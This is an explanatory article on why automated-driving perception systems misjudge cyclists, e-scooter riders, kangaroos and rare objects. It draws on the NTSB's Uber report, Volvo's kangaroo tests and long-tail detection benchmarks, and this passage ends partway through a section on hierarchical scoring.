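By the time the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to stop the SUV. Stopping from 43 mph within the software's braking limits would have taken about 40 metres, and the SUV had about 22 metres left. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. After the crash, Uber adopted a limit that lets braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph by the same calculation. The delay made the crash worse, but the earlier errors in predicting the woman's path had used up most of the time available to prevent it.

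The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before. It reported that emergency braking was not enabled while the software was driving. The final report replaced these timings and described the braking rules in more detail.

The SUV also had a Volvo system that could brake automatically for pedestrians and bicyclists, but this system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation,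 a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The probable cause

Investigators attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she kept the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

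The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and lacking measures against their complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

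About five months earlier, Uber had begun testing with one person in each car instead of two, which removed a possible safeguard. The company also recorded its drivers on video, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Why Tempe was not simply a missing category

Uber's software already had labels for both pedestrians and bicyclists, so adding a bicyclist category could not have solved the problem. The software applied the bicycle label to the woman 2.6 seconds before impact.

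The bicycle label was also misleading, because the woman was walking and the software predicted that she would ride along the lane. Better bicycle detection might have produced that wrong prediction sooner.

The NTSB's analysis identifies three reasons for the wrong forecast: the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions when her label changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Better training data might have helped with the first, but the other two were design choices in how the software predicted paths.

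A lack of suitable training examples may still have contributed, though the evidence does not establish this. A person pushing a bicycle combines the outlines of a pedestrian and a bicycle, and this person was crossing at night. The NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and does not examine whether Uber's training images included enough people pushing bicycles.

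The NTSB report's wording on the role of crosswalks can be confusing. One passage says that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The later analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. The second description fits the rest of the report better, since the crosswalk rule was part of path prediction.

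The omission of jaywalkers does resemble the subcase assumption, because the goals that Uber's software assigned to pedestrians did not include jaywalking. Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, its drivers reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and the company trained drivers to expect them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. When Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It also predicted that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before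 impact. This version included other changes, so the rerun does not show which change corrected the label.

Keeping a tracked object's history matters even when every label is correct. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) points out that a cyclist can be walking beside a bicycle on the pavement one moment and riding at 30 mph the next. A detector should change its label when that happens, but the tracker still needs to treat the cyclist as the same person.

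### Early evidence of weak bicyclist detection

Tests from around the time of the Tempe crash show that some detectors had trouble with bicyclists. Deep3DBox, developed by researchers at George Mason University and the robotaxi company Zoox, estimates three-dimensional boxes around objects from ordinary camera images. Fairley's *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem* reports that in early 2017 it detected 89 percent of the cars in a standard benchmark but only 74 percent of the bicycles. It correctly estimated the orientation of 88 percent of the cars and 59 percent of the bicycles. Fairley presents these figures as shares of the objects, but they may be average precision and a related orientation score, which such benchmarks usually report.

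The larger gap was in orientation, which helps a predictor tell whether a bicyclist is riding along the road or across it.

Fairley notes that most training images at the time showed cars, and far fewer showed bicycles. Nuno Vasconcelos, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told him that bicycles are also smaller than cars and vary more in shape and colour. The benchmark scores cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. The scores also came from a method that used only camera images, whereas most test cars also had lidar and radar. Jana Košecká, one of the Deep3DBox researchers, said commercial systems were already doing better because companies had collected much larger datasets.

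Researchers at Stanford found a larger gap when they tested a 2016 Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that is not fully self-driving. One of them, Heather Knight, estimated that the car correctly classified 30 percent of other cars and 1 percent of bicyclists, according to Cycling Weekly's *Autopilot car could be 'fatal' to cyclists, study's researcher concludes*. The car did detect that a cyclist was present, so the 1 percent figure covers only how often it identified bicyclists correctly.

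In a separate study, researchers developed a way to check perception software for mistakes in video and found an error consistent with the effect of viewing angle. According to road.cc, a cycling news site, the software labelled a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre looked like a thin vertical line. This single example doesn't show how often the error happens.

### Tesla's supervised system in Queensland

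A more recent test found similar confusion with another kind of rider. Zuduo Zheng, a professor at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used a Tesla Model Y with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on Queensland roads every day for more than 100 days, with a human driver supervising and taking over when necessary. They recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important weakness in interpreting the road (Zheng, 2026, *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days*).

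The system repeatedly mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. The two look alike because both stand upright, but a scooter can move much faster than someone on foot. Zheng also reports trouble with roundabouts, railway crossings, merging traffic and school-zone speed limits. The team intervened on every trip, although he says the car often drove smoothly and precisely.

The log is good evidence that these errors occur on ordinary roads. Zheng says most of the events involved everyday situations, so testers can find the errors without waiting for rare conditions. Repeated errors of the same kind also give engineers something specific to investigate.

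The 500 events cover many different problems, and Zheng does not say how many involved e-scooter riders. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many riders the car passed. The total is not a crash rate either, because it includes weaknesses that did not require anyone to take over.

The log also doesn't show why the system confused scooter riders with pedestrians. Tesla may have trained it on too few scooter riders, the system's categories may not separate the two groups well, or the riders may have been too far away to tell apart from pedestrians. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the training data or a controlled test with the same kind of rider at different distances and angles.

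### Cyclist crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has published the most detailed record of driverless cars around cyclists. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts nine cyclist crashes involving an injury, 86 percent fewer than the 65 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

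Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, using the reports that companies must submit to the US road-safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and the estimated number of miles people drove in the same counties. The comparison excludes freeways. It also gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city.

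Waymo also raises the human figure above the number in police records, because the regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of cyclist crashes would be about 44 instead of 65, and Waymo's nine would still be about 80 percent lower.

Nine is a small count, so chance could have affected it. Its standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 17, which corresponds to a reduction of 74 to 94 percent if the human estimate of 65 is correct. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found an 82 percent reduction in cyclist crashes involving an injury, which is consistent with the newer figure.

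Waymo still cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. To match police records, it also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle. A cyclist who swerved to avoid a Waymo and fell without touching it would not be counted.

Close calls are also missing. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo cars and cyclists. Close calls can reveal a perception error before anyone is hurt, but we can't calculate a rate from them, or from Zheng's log, without the number of encounters.

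Outside analysis of Waymo's crash reports broadly supports its safety record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In three, a car or bicycle ran into the side of a Waymo at an intersection. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes. It also covered all road users, so it provides little evidence about cyclist detection.

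Even a reliable crash rate measures the performance of the whole car, not just its detector. A car may misclassify a cyclist as a pedestrian and still avoid them, especially if it can brake for an object without classifying it. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars do not routinely fail to avoid cyclists, but we can't tell from it how often they misclassify them.

The result also applies only to Waymo. Tesla's system in Queensland had different software and a human supervisor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that submits driverless crash reports to the US regulator, but it compares the mix of crash types rather than crashes per mile, so it cannot show whether other driverless fleets hit cyclists more or less often than human drivers do.

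## Why did Volvo's animal detection fail on kangaroos?

In June 2017, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that kangaroos were confusing Volvo's animal detection system, which Volvo had developed on moose in Sweden. Volvo's engineers had expected trouble with kangaroos for years, although the story is often retold as engineers forgetting to put kangaroos in the training data. One of the two faults the engineers described was in how the system judged distance.

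### From Swedish moose to Australian kangaroos

Volvo based its animal detection on the pedestrian-braking system it had introduced in 2010. To collect data, a team spent an evening in a safari park, driving slowly along a trail baited with fodder and filming moose, red deer and fallow deer. In *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals*, Volvo said the first version would respond only to animals large enough to injure people in the car. Sweden had just over 47,000 road accidents with wild animals in 2010, about 7,000 of them with moose. A moose is especially dangerous because it often ends up on the bonnet and windscreen.

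The first version of Volvo's system was never meant to detect kangaroos. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, said so in an interview for CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, published before the system went on sale. He said Volvo would have to film kangaroos in their natural environment to add them. He also foresaw the problem with jumping, saying that pedestrians "keep on the surface" but that the image processing would have to account for a jumping animal.

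In late 2015, a Volvo team began filming and studying kangaroos at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra. The company announced that it wanted to build the first system to detect kangaroos and brake for them at highway speeds. It cited more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year in Australia, which cost over 75 million Australian dollars in insurance claims. It described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows it had studied in Sweden.

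The original feature, Large Animal Detection, went on sale in 2016. In 2017, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the ABC that 18 months of study at Tidbinbilla had not produced a reliable way to detect kangaroos, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*.

### A braking feature or a self-driving car?

Volvo's 2015 announcement describes a system that warns a human driver and brakes if the driver does not react. Magnusson said in the announcement that the technology was not designed to take responsibility away from drivers. Many headlines, including the World Economic Forum's, still described the problem as one with self-driving cars.

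Volvo was also testing self-driving cars in Australia at the time, which helps explain the confusion. Just Auto, a trade news site, reported that the vehicles at Tidbinbilla were self-driving prototypes of the XC90, a large Volvo SUV. It added that the kangaroo technology evolved from City Safety, the automatic braking system in Volvo's ordinary cars. The prototypes may therefore have shared sensors or software with the cars on sale, but Volvo has not published what the two had in common.

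These reports describe a detection system that did not work reliably during development, and none of them describes a self-driving Volvo hitting a kangaroo. Large Animal Detection, the feature that customers could buy, did not cover kangaroos, but Volvo had announced that limitation in advance.

### How a hop changes the estimated distance

One of the two reasons Pickett gave the ABC for the failure was that the system misjudged distance. It used the ground as its reference point, so a kangaroo in mid-air "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer", he said.

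A single camera can estimate the distance to an object from the place where the object touches the ground. On a flat road, the feet of a distant animal appear close to the horizon, and those of a nearby animal appear lower in the image. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give the standard formula. With H for the camera's height above the road, f for its focal length in pixels and y for the number of pixels between the horizon and the animal's feet, the distance is

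Z = f × H / y

The formula assumes that the ground is flat, that the camera's height and tilt are known, and that the object is standing on the ground. A hopping kangaroo breaks the last assumption. If its feet are at height h, they are only H − h below the camera, so they appear closer to the horizon:

y = f × (H − h) / Z

Software that still assumes the feet are on the road puts this smaller y into the first formula. The focal length cancels out, which leaves

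estimated distance = true distance × H / (H − h)

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away has its feet half a metre off the ground, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.4 / (1.4 − 0.5), or about 47 metres. The table gives the results for other heights.

| Height of the feet | Estimated distance (true distance 30 m) |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 m |
| 0.1 m | 32 m |
| 0.3 m | 38 m |
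| 0.5 m | 47 m |
| 0.7 m | 60 m |
| 1.0 m | 105 m |
| 1.4 m | No finite answer, because the feet are level with the horizon |

The calculation illustrates the principle but is not Volvo's algorithm, which the company has not published. It matches Pickett's description because the estimated distance grows as the animal rises and returns to the correct value when it lands. *Les kangourous posent problème aux voitures autonomes de Volvo*, from the Belgian news site Data News, reports Pickett as saying that a kangaroo appears closer than it really is after landing. The formula doesn't predict this, and Pickett's words in English don't necessarily mean this.

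A higher camera would reduce the error. With the camera at 2.5 metres, roughly the height of a truck's windscreen, the same hop would give an estimate of 37.5 metres.

The error in speed can be worse than the error in distance. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 28 metres per second, and the kangaroo is hopping across the road. The kangaroo takes about 0.32 seconds to rise half a metre to the top of its hop, and the car covers about 9 metres in that time. If the kangaroo takes off 39 metres away, it is 30 metres away at the top, but the estimated distance has risen from 39 to 47 metres. Software that calculated speed from those two estimates would show the kangaroo moving away at 24 metres per second. As the kangaroo came down, the software would show it approaching at 80 metres per second. Gilboy describes this effect in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos* as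 the animal appearing to approach and retreat rapidly.

Real tracking software would probably smooth out some of these jumps, but smoothing can't remove the error completely because a hop can only make the estimate too long.

Small errors in the image also matter more at a distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.6 metres when the kangaroo is 30 metres away and about 2.6 metres when it is 60 metres away. A hop that lifts the kangaroo's feet half a metre moves them about 17 pixels in the image at 30 metres. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out limits of this kind for a cruise control system that measured the distance to other vehicles with one camera. Such a system has little reason to allow for objects in the air, because cars and trucks keep their wheels on the road.

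### A body that changes shape

Pickett's second reason was that a kangaroo's outline changes depending on whether it is sitting at the roadside, standing there or moving, he said in remarks quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017). He compared detecting kangaroos to recognising people, who vary in height and clothing but can be identified by how they walk.

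A kangaroo's outline changes much more than a moose's. A moose has a horizontal body on four long legs whether it is standing or walking. A kangaroo can be upright on its hind legs and tail, bent forward to graze, or stretched out in mid-hop. A detector trained on standing kangaroos could therefore miss hopping ones for the same reason that one trained on pedestrians can miss bicyclists.

The two faults need separate tests, because a detector could recognize kangaroos and still misjudge their distance. Engineers can check recognition by counting how often the detector finds kangaroos in each posture. To check distance, they have to compare its estimates with measured distances while the animals are in the air.

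### Why did radar not solve the problem?

Volvo's system had a radar sensor in the grille as well as a camera in the windscreen. Radar measures distance without relying on the position of a kangaroo's feet, so in principle it should have corrected the camera's distance estimate.

Accounts of how the system combined its sensors differ. According to The Truth About Cars, the camera matched animal shapes to a database and the radar measured the distance. *Hazard identification software can't make sense of kangaroos* (2024) reports that the camera and radar together tracked an animal's distance, using the ground as a reference. According to Volvo's 2015 announcement, the radar detected moving objects, and the camera determined their direction and helped the computer decide how to respond. The announcement does not specify which sensor measured the distance.

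One likely obstacle is that the system had to identify an object before braking for it. CarAdvice asked Magnusson whether programming the system for many individual animals was inefficient. He replied that identification prevents unnecessary braking, since a moving object could be a pedestrian or a plastic bag. Under such a rule, the car may not brake if the camera does not recognise the kangaroo, even if the radar clearly detects an object 30 metres ahead.

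The identification rule would explain why a changing shape caused trouble, but not why Pickett complained about distance. The distance problem may have come from how the software matches camera detections to radar returns. If the camera places an animal at 47 metres and the radar places it at 30, the software may treat them as two objects and confirm neither. Or Pickett may have been describing only the camera's estimate. Volvo has not published enough to settle the question.

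Radar was also not ready to take over identifying animals. SAE International's *Boaring in on Vehicle-to-Animal Road Safety* (2020) reports that researchers at two German universities were still studying how to tell animals apart with micro-Doppler radar, which picks up the small movements of body parts such as legs.

Volvo's early plans included an infrared camera, but Magnusson told CarAdvice that the company had ruled out heat detection because of its cost and its poorer accuracy in heavy rain. An infrared camera might have made a warm animal easier to find at dusk, but a single one would not have fixed the distance error, because the same geometry applies to any camera.

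### Would more kangaroo images have helped?

The common explanation, that the training data lacked kangaroos, is partly right. Volvo's early footage was of moose and deer, and Magnusson said the system needed footage of kangaroos before it could detect them. Labelled images of kangaroos sitting, standing and hopping would probably have improved recognition. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (2023) notes that such images were so scarce that other researchers generated synthetic ones.

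More training images would not have corrected a rule that assumes every animal is on the ground, because a box drawn on a camera image does not record how far away the animal is. If engineers had programmed the ground-contact formula into the software, a detector trained on a million labelled kangaroos would find the animals more often but still place the airborne ones too far away.

This is less clear if the software learned from data how to estimate distance. Van Dijk and de Croon studied what MonoDepth, a neural network that estimates distance from a single image, had learned. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of street images and pasted them into other images at up to three times the original distance. In one set of images they changed the object's size and vertical position together, as would happen in reality. In two other sets they changed only the size or only the position.

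When only an object's vertical position changed, MonoDepth still estimated its distance fairly well, though with more scatter and a slight tendency to overestimate. Changing only the object's size did not affect the estimate at all. The network had learned to judge distance by where an object meets the ground, although nobody had programmed that rule. The rule worked well on the KITTI street images used in the study because they mostly show objects resting on flat roads.

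A ground-contact error can therefore come from training data too, but the missing examples would be of objects off the ground, with measured distances. Training a network on thousands of standing kangaroos would not correct the error, because the ground-contact rule works for standing animals. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test a hopping animal, and Volvo has not disclosed whether its system used a programmed formula or a learned estimate.

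They also pasted a dog and a refrigerator into street images. MonoDepth did not reliably detect either one, and in the examples shown, it treated them as flat road. So besides misjudging an object's distance, the network can miss an unfamiliar object entirely.

An alternative is to judge distance by size. If an animal's real height is S and its height in the image is s pixels, then Z = f × S / s. This works for an airborne animal, but it requires the animal's real height, which varies a great deal among kangaroos. A big male red kangaroo can reach 2 metres, according to the clean-energy news site CleanTechnica, and most are smaller. If the software used 2 metres for S, it would place a kangaroo 1 metre tall at twice its true distance. A kangaroo's height also changes when it crouches or leans forward, so the changing shape that makes kangaroos hard to recognise also makes their distance hard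 to judge.

Newer methods combine several clues to distance. The model in *GVDepth* (2024) estimates how uncertain each clue is before merging them. In one example, it gave much less weight to vertical position for a car whose contact with the ground was not visible. A model like this could in principle rely less on a kangaroo's feet, but the published example is a car. *CHARM3R* (2025) notes that recent methods for detecting objects in three dimensions with a single camera still assume flat ground, and that the standard KITTI and nuScenes datasets are mostly flat.

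### What "large animal" left out

Volvo's documents define "large animal" much more narrowly than the name suggests, so we can't assume the category includes kangaroos just because they are large animals.

*Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, in Volvo Cars' owner's manual, gives moose and horses as examples of large animals. To detect one, the camera needs a clear view of the animal's outline directly from the side, and the animal must be moving in a normal pattern. The manual's pictures show animals standing still or walking slowly. It warns that the system may miss an animal that is running, partly hidden, or facing toward or away from the car. The manual also excludes smaller animals such as dogs and cats.

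A kangaroo bounding across a highway falls outside these conditions even if the software has a perfect list of species. The category depended as much on how a moose usually crosses a road as on its size. A galloping horse would fall outside it too, so the category did not fully cover even the animals it was designed for.

The same manual defines a cyclist as an adult on an adult's bicycle, with the outlines of the body and the bicycle clearly visible. A child on a small bicycle does not meet this definition.

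Volvo's system judged an animal's distance from where it appeared to stand, which assumes that the animal stays on the ground. Gilboy points out that moose stay fairly level with the ground as they move, so the flaw was hard to notice in Sweden. More tests on moose would not have revealed it, because it appears only when an animal leaves the ground.

Some journalists assumed that Volvo's animal detection would cover kangaroos. Shortly before the feature went on sale, the car-shopping site Cars.com reported in *Man or Moose* that Volvo had designed it for moose, elk, deer and kangaroos, although Magnusson had already said that the first version would not detect kangaroos.

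Volvo Australia's managing director, Kevin McCann, told the Guardian that Volvo called the kangaroo project "small animal detection" rather than using the term "large animal", according to *Volvo self driving cars trouble recognizing kangaroos*. He also said that any company working on self-driving cars would have to do the same development work, and that the process was long.

McCann's defence is reasonable but limited. Volvo went to Australia to find out how its technology handled kangaroos, and it reported a problem before selling a kangaroo detector. But the tests could reveal the problem only because Volvo already knew that kangaroos mattered and had sent a team to film them, so similar tests wouldn't reveal a problem with an animal that nobody at the company had thought of.

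### Kangaroos and driving systems since 2017

There is little public evidence that Volvo has solved the problem. The 2024 article reports that Large Animal Detection could recognise moose, elk, horses and deer but still could not handle kangaroos. The camera in a later model, the XC40, still needs to see the animal directly from the side, according to the manual (Volvo Cars, *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*).

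In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert, which uses detections from one car to warn other drivers of an animal on or near the road ahead. The company plans to offer it in Europe, the United States and Canada, but its announcement doesn't list Australia.

Lidar could have avoided the ground-contact error, since it measures distance directly. Volvo's EX90 electric SUV, introduced in Australia in 2024, was its first car with lidar. Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* reports that Volvo has dropped lidar for 2026 after ending its contract with the supplier. Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 cars without a lidar* says the company began building the cars without lidar because of customer demand and limited supply, and that they meet its safety standards with or without it.

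Evidence about Tesla's systems is mostly anecdotal. In a 2019 opinion piece, the Australian electric-car news site The Driven wrote that Tesla's Autopilot did not yet seem to recognise kangaroos. CleanTechnica later described two drivers' experiences. One driver's video shows a Tesla on Autopilot stopping for a small kangaroo that had leapt into the road and paused there. The other driver's car did not stop in time, and the collision damaged a headlight. Two cases are too few to show how often either outcome happens. The video also provides little evidence about distance errors during a hop, because the kangaroo was standing on the road when the car stopped.

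Tesla released its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in Australia in September 2025. It uses cameras without radar or lidar, so it cannot measure distance directly. For The Driven's *Tesla FSD Supervised tested* (2025), a reviewer drove almost 700 kilometres in and around Melbourne over five days, including at dawn and dusk, when kangaroos are most active. He was very impressed, but the review does not mention any kangaroos.

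The Queensland trial that found confusion between e-scooter riders and pedestrians also provides little evidence of how the system would handle a kangaroo. *First-hand Reports* (Zheng, 2026) does not mention kangaroos among the system's recurring problems, and none appear in the 64 events it describes up to April 2026. In one event, the car slowed almost to a stop for a puppy running beside the road, and in another it moved gently around an ibis. All but two of the events took place in suburbs, whereas kangaroos are mainly a hazard on country roads.

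Tesla has far more data than any reviewer. In an October 2026 submission, it told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its cars had driven more than 160 million kilometres in Australia and New Zealand with the supervised system switched on (Information Age, *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027*, 2026). A useful test would compare kangaroo strikes over that distance with those by human drivers on the same roads at the same times of day. Even then, the result would measure the system and its supervising drivers together, because a driver who brakes for a kangaroo prevents the collision that would have revealed the system's error.

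Waymo also wants to run trials in Australia. Its director of engineering, Nick Pelly, has said that the fundamentals of driving are much the same everywhere. But he acknowledged that Sydney's narrower streets and hazards such as kangaroos would require significant retraining, according to Libatique in *Waymo in talks to test driverless taxis on Sydney roads*. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, so they would not have to use the position of a kangaroo's feet to judge how far away it is. They would still have to recognise the animal and predict where it will hop next.

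## How well do detectors recognise rare objects?

Detectors' weak recognition of bicyclists and kangaroos is part of a wider problem. In tests on public driving data, detectors that do well on cars and adult pedestrians do much worse on strollers, children and debris, and results from 2026 still show this gap. Some detectors miss a rare object entirely, while others locate it well but label it wrongly.

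### CODA, a test made of unusual objects

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 real driving scenes and labelled 5,937 objects in 34 categories, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Each object had to be blocking, or about to block, a path the car might take. It also had to either fall outside six common categories, including car and cyclist, or be an unusual example of one of them. More than 90 percent of the objects fell outside the common categories.

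Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. Software grouped the lidar points into objects, then removed buildings and other background, along with anything an existing detector recognised as a common object. People checked the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept 1,057.

The team tested detectors trained on three ordinary driving datasets. It ignored the names the detectors gave to objects and measured average recall, the share of labelled objects found, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how closely a box must fit. It did not use precision because the annotators had labelled only the unusual objects, so a correct box around an ordinary car would have counted as a false alarm.

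The best result was 12.8 percent, from a RetinaNet detector trained on the BDD100K dataset. The same detector reached 40.4 percent on BDD100K's own validation images.

RetinaNet's average recall of 12.8 percent understates the share of objects it found, because average recall also falls when a box fits loosely. When a box needed only 50 percent overlap to count, RetinaNet found 23.2 percent of the objects. CODA is also harder than a random sample of rare objects, because the search had removed many objects that a detector could already recognise.

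RetinaNet detected unusual objects poorly even when they belonged to categories it had been trained on. Its average recall was 27.5 percent for the unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in CODA.

Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an "open-world" detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown". Its average recall over all of CODA was 8.3 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for the standard detector it was based on, which was trained on the same dataset. For objects outside the common categories, ORE's recall averaged only 3.4 percent. Its small gain over the standard detector also required extra labelled images to teach it how unknown objects differ from background.

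These results are from 2022 and cover detectors that used only camera images. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) tests newer vision-language models on CODA-LM, a later dataset based on CODA. That test specifies which part of the image to examine, so it measures how well a model can describe a stroller or a piece of debris, but not whether the model would have noticed the object by itself.

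### Common and rare categories in nuScenes

CODA mixes rarity with other difficulties, such as a change of country between training and testing. Peri and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by retraining existing detectors on 18 nuScenes categories instead of the standard ten. They called the task long-tailed 3D detection. Common categories have more than 50,000 labelled examples each, medium ones have 5,000 to 50,000, and rare ones have fewer than 5,000.

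*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison, and a 2026 revision includes recent detectors. The scores in the table are average precision multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 39.0 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
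| CCF | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 47.1 |
| Late fusion | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |
| Late fusion with perfect camera boxes | Both | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 77.1 |

CCF, published in 2026, comes within a point of the best practical result on common categories but scores only 9.2 on rare ones. Good performance on cars and adults is therefore weak evidence of good performance on strollers.

Showing a detector its rare examples more often helps only slightly. *GA-EIRFS* (2026) used a version of this method to train CenterPoint on the standard ten categories. In one run, the average score for the five rarest categories rose from 39.3 to 41.0, while the average for the five most frequent rose from 71.2 to 71.6. Even the five rarest were still far from extremely rare, since construction vehicles had 11,050 examples.

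### What a camera adds to lidar

According to Ma and colleagues, a stroller may return so few lidar points that even people struggle to find it in the data. A camera can supply the missing detail.

Peri and colleagues first combined camera and lidar detections with a simple filter that kept only the lidar boxes within a set distance of a camera detection. This raised CenterPoint's score on rare categories, which a change in training had already improved slightly, from 4.3 to 9.4. The camera detector alone scored only 2.9 on these categories, so the two detectors were making different mistakes.

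Ma and colleagues' "late fusion" runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image, and matches boxes that overlap. If matched boxes have different labels, it keeps the lidar's box and the camera's label. It lowers the scores of unmatched lidar boxes and discards unmatched camera detections.

If both detectors give the same name, the system combines their scores:

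p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

Here c is the category and p(c) is its prior probability, before evidence from either sensor. The formula assumes that, for a given category, the two sensors' readings are independent. Suppose a stroller has a prior probability of 0.1, and the camera and lidar detectors give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The value for "stroller" is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5, and for "not a stroller" it is 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.39. Scaling these values to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.79 for a stroller, higher than either detector gave. The team adjusted p(c) for each category to get the best validation score, so the system's outputs are not true probabilities.

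Late fusion raised the rare score to 29.2, with part of the gain coming from extra training images. The rare score was 16.9 before the camera detector was trained on images from outside nuScenes, and 23.5 afterwards. Better ways of combining the detectors' scores accounted for the rest of the gain.

In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that a shortage of examples causes much of the gap. Their detector takes its camera detections from OWLv2, a model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, and scores 27.6 on rare categories. When they replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, the score fell to 12.2. The two camera models also differ in design, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole drop. FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car, and the team suggests using it to label recordings.

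The last row of the table shows that the lidar detector located most rare objects but could not reliably classify them. Ma and colleagues gave late fusion perfect camera boxes, taken from the annotations, and left the lidar detector unchanged. The rare score rose to 73.6. Average precision cannot exceed recall, so the lidar detector must have placed usable boxes on roughly three quarters of the rare objects, averaged over the categories.

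Objects are harder to recognise at a distance, though the difference varies by category. Late fusion scored 90.2 for adults within 30 metres of the car and 63.9 for those farther away. The score fell from 81.3 to 26.5 for bicycles and from 37.0 to 1.5 for children, but only from 42.0 to 40.5 for strollers. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, which leaves little time to brake for a child recognised only within that distance.

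Late fusion took 360 milliseconds per scene on the team's hardware, even with its two detectors running at the same time. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues say the methods they compared would need further engineering to run in real time. Peri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (2026), brings this work together. In it, Peri emphasises another use, which is searching recorded drives for rare events that matter for safety.

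### Partial credit for a related name

If a detector labels a child "adult", ordinary average precision counts two errors, a missed child and a false detection of an adult. Peri and colleagues consider a wrong label less serious than a miss, so they introduced hierarchical average precision, which uses nuScenes's category tree. The tree groups adults, children, police officers and strollers under pedestrians, and cars, trucks and bicycles under vehicles.

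The measure has three levels. The first is ordinary average precision. The second ignores a false alarm if the box is on an object from the same branch of the category tree, and the third ignores it if the object is from any category in the tree.

Suppose a detector draws accurate boxes around an adult and the stroller they are pushing, but labels both "adult". Under ordinary scoring, the stroller's box is a wrong "adult" detection, so precision for adults is 1/2. At the second level, that box doesn't count, so precision for adults is 1/1. Recall for strollers is 0/1 either way. The table compares this error with two others.

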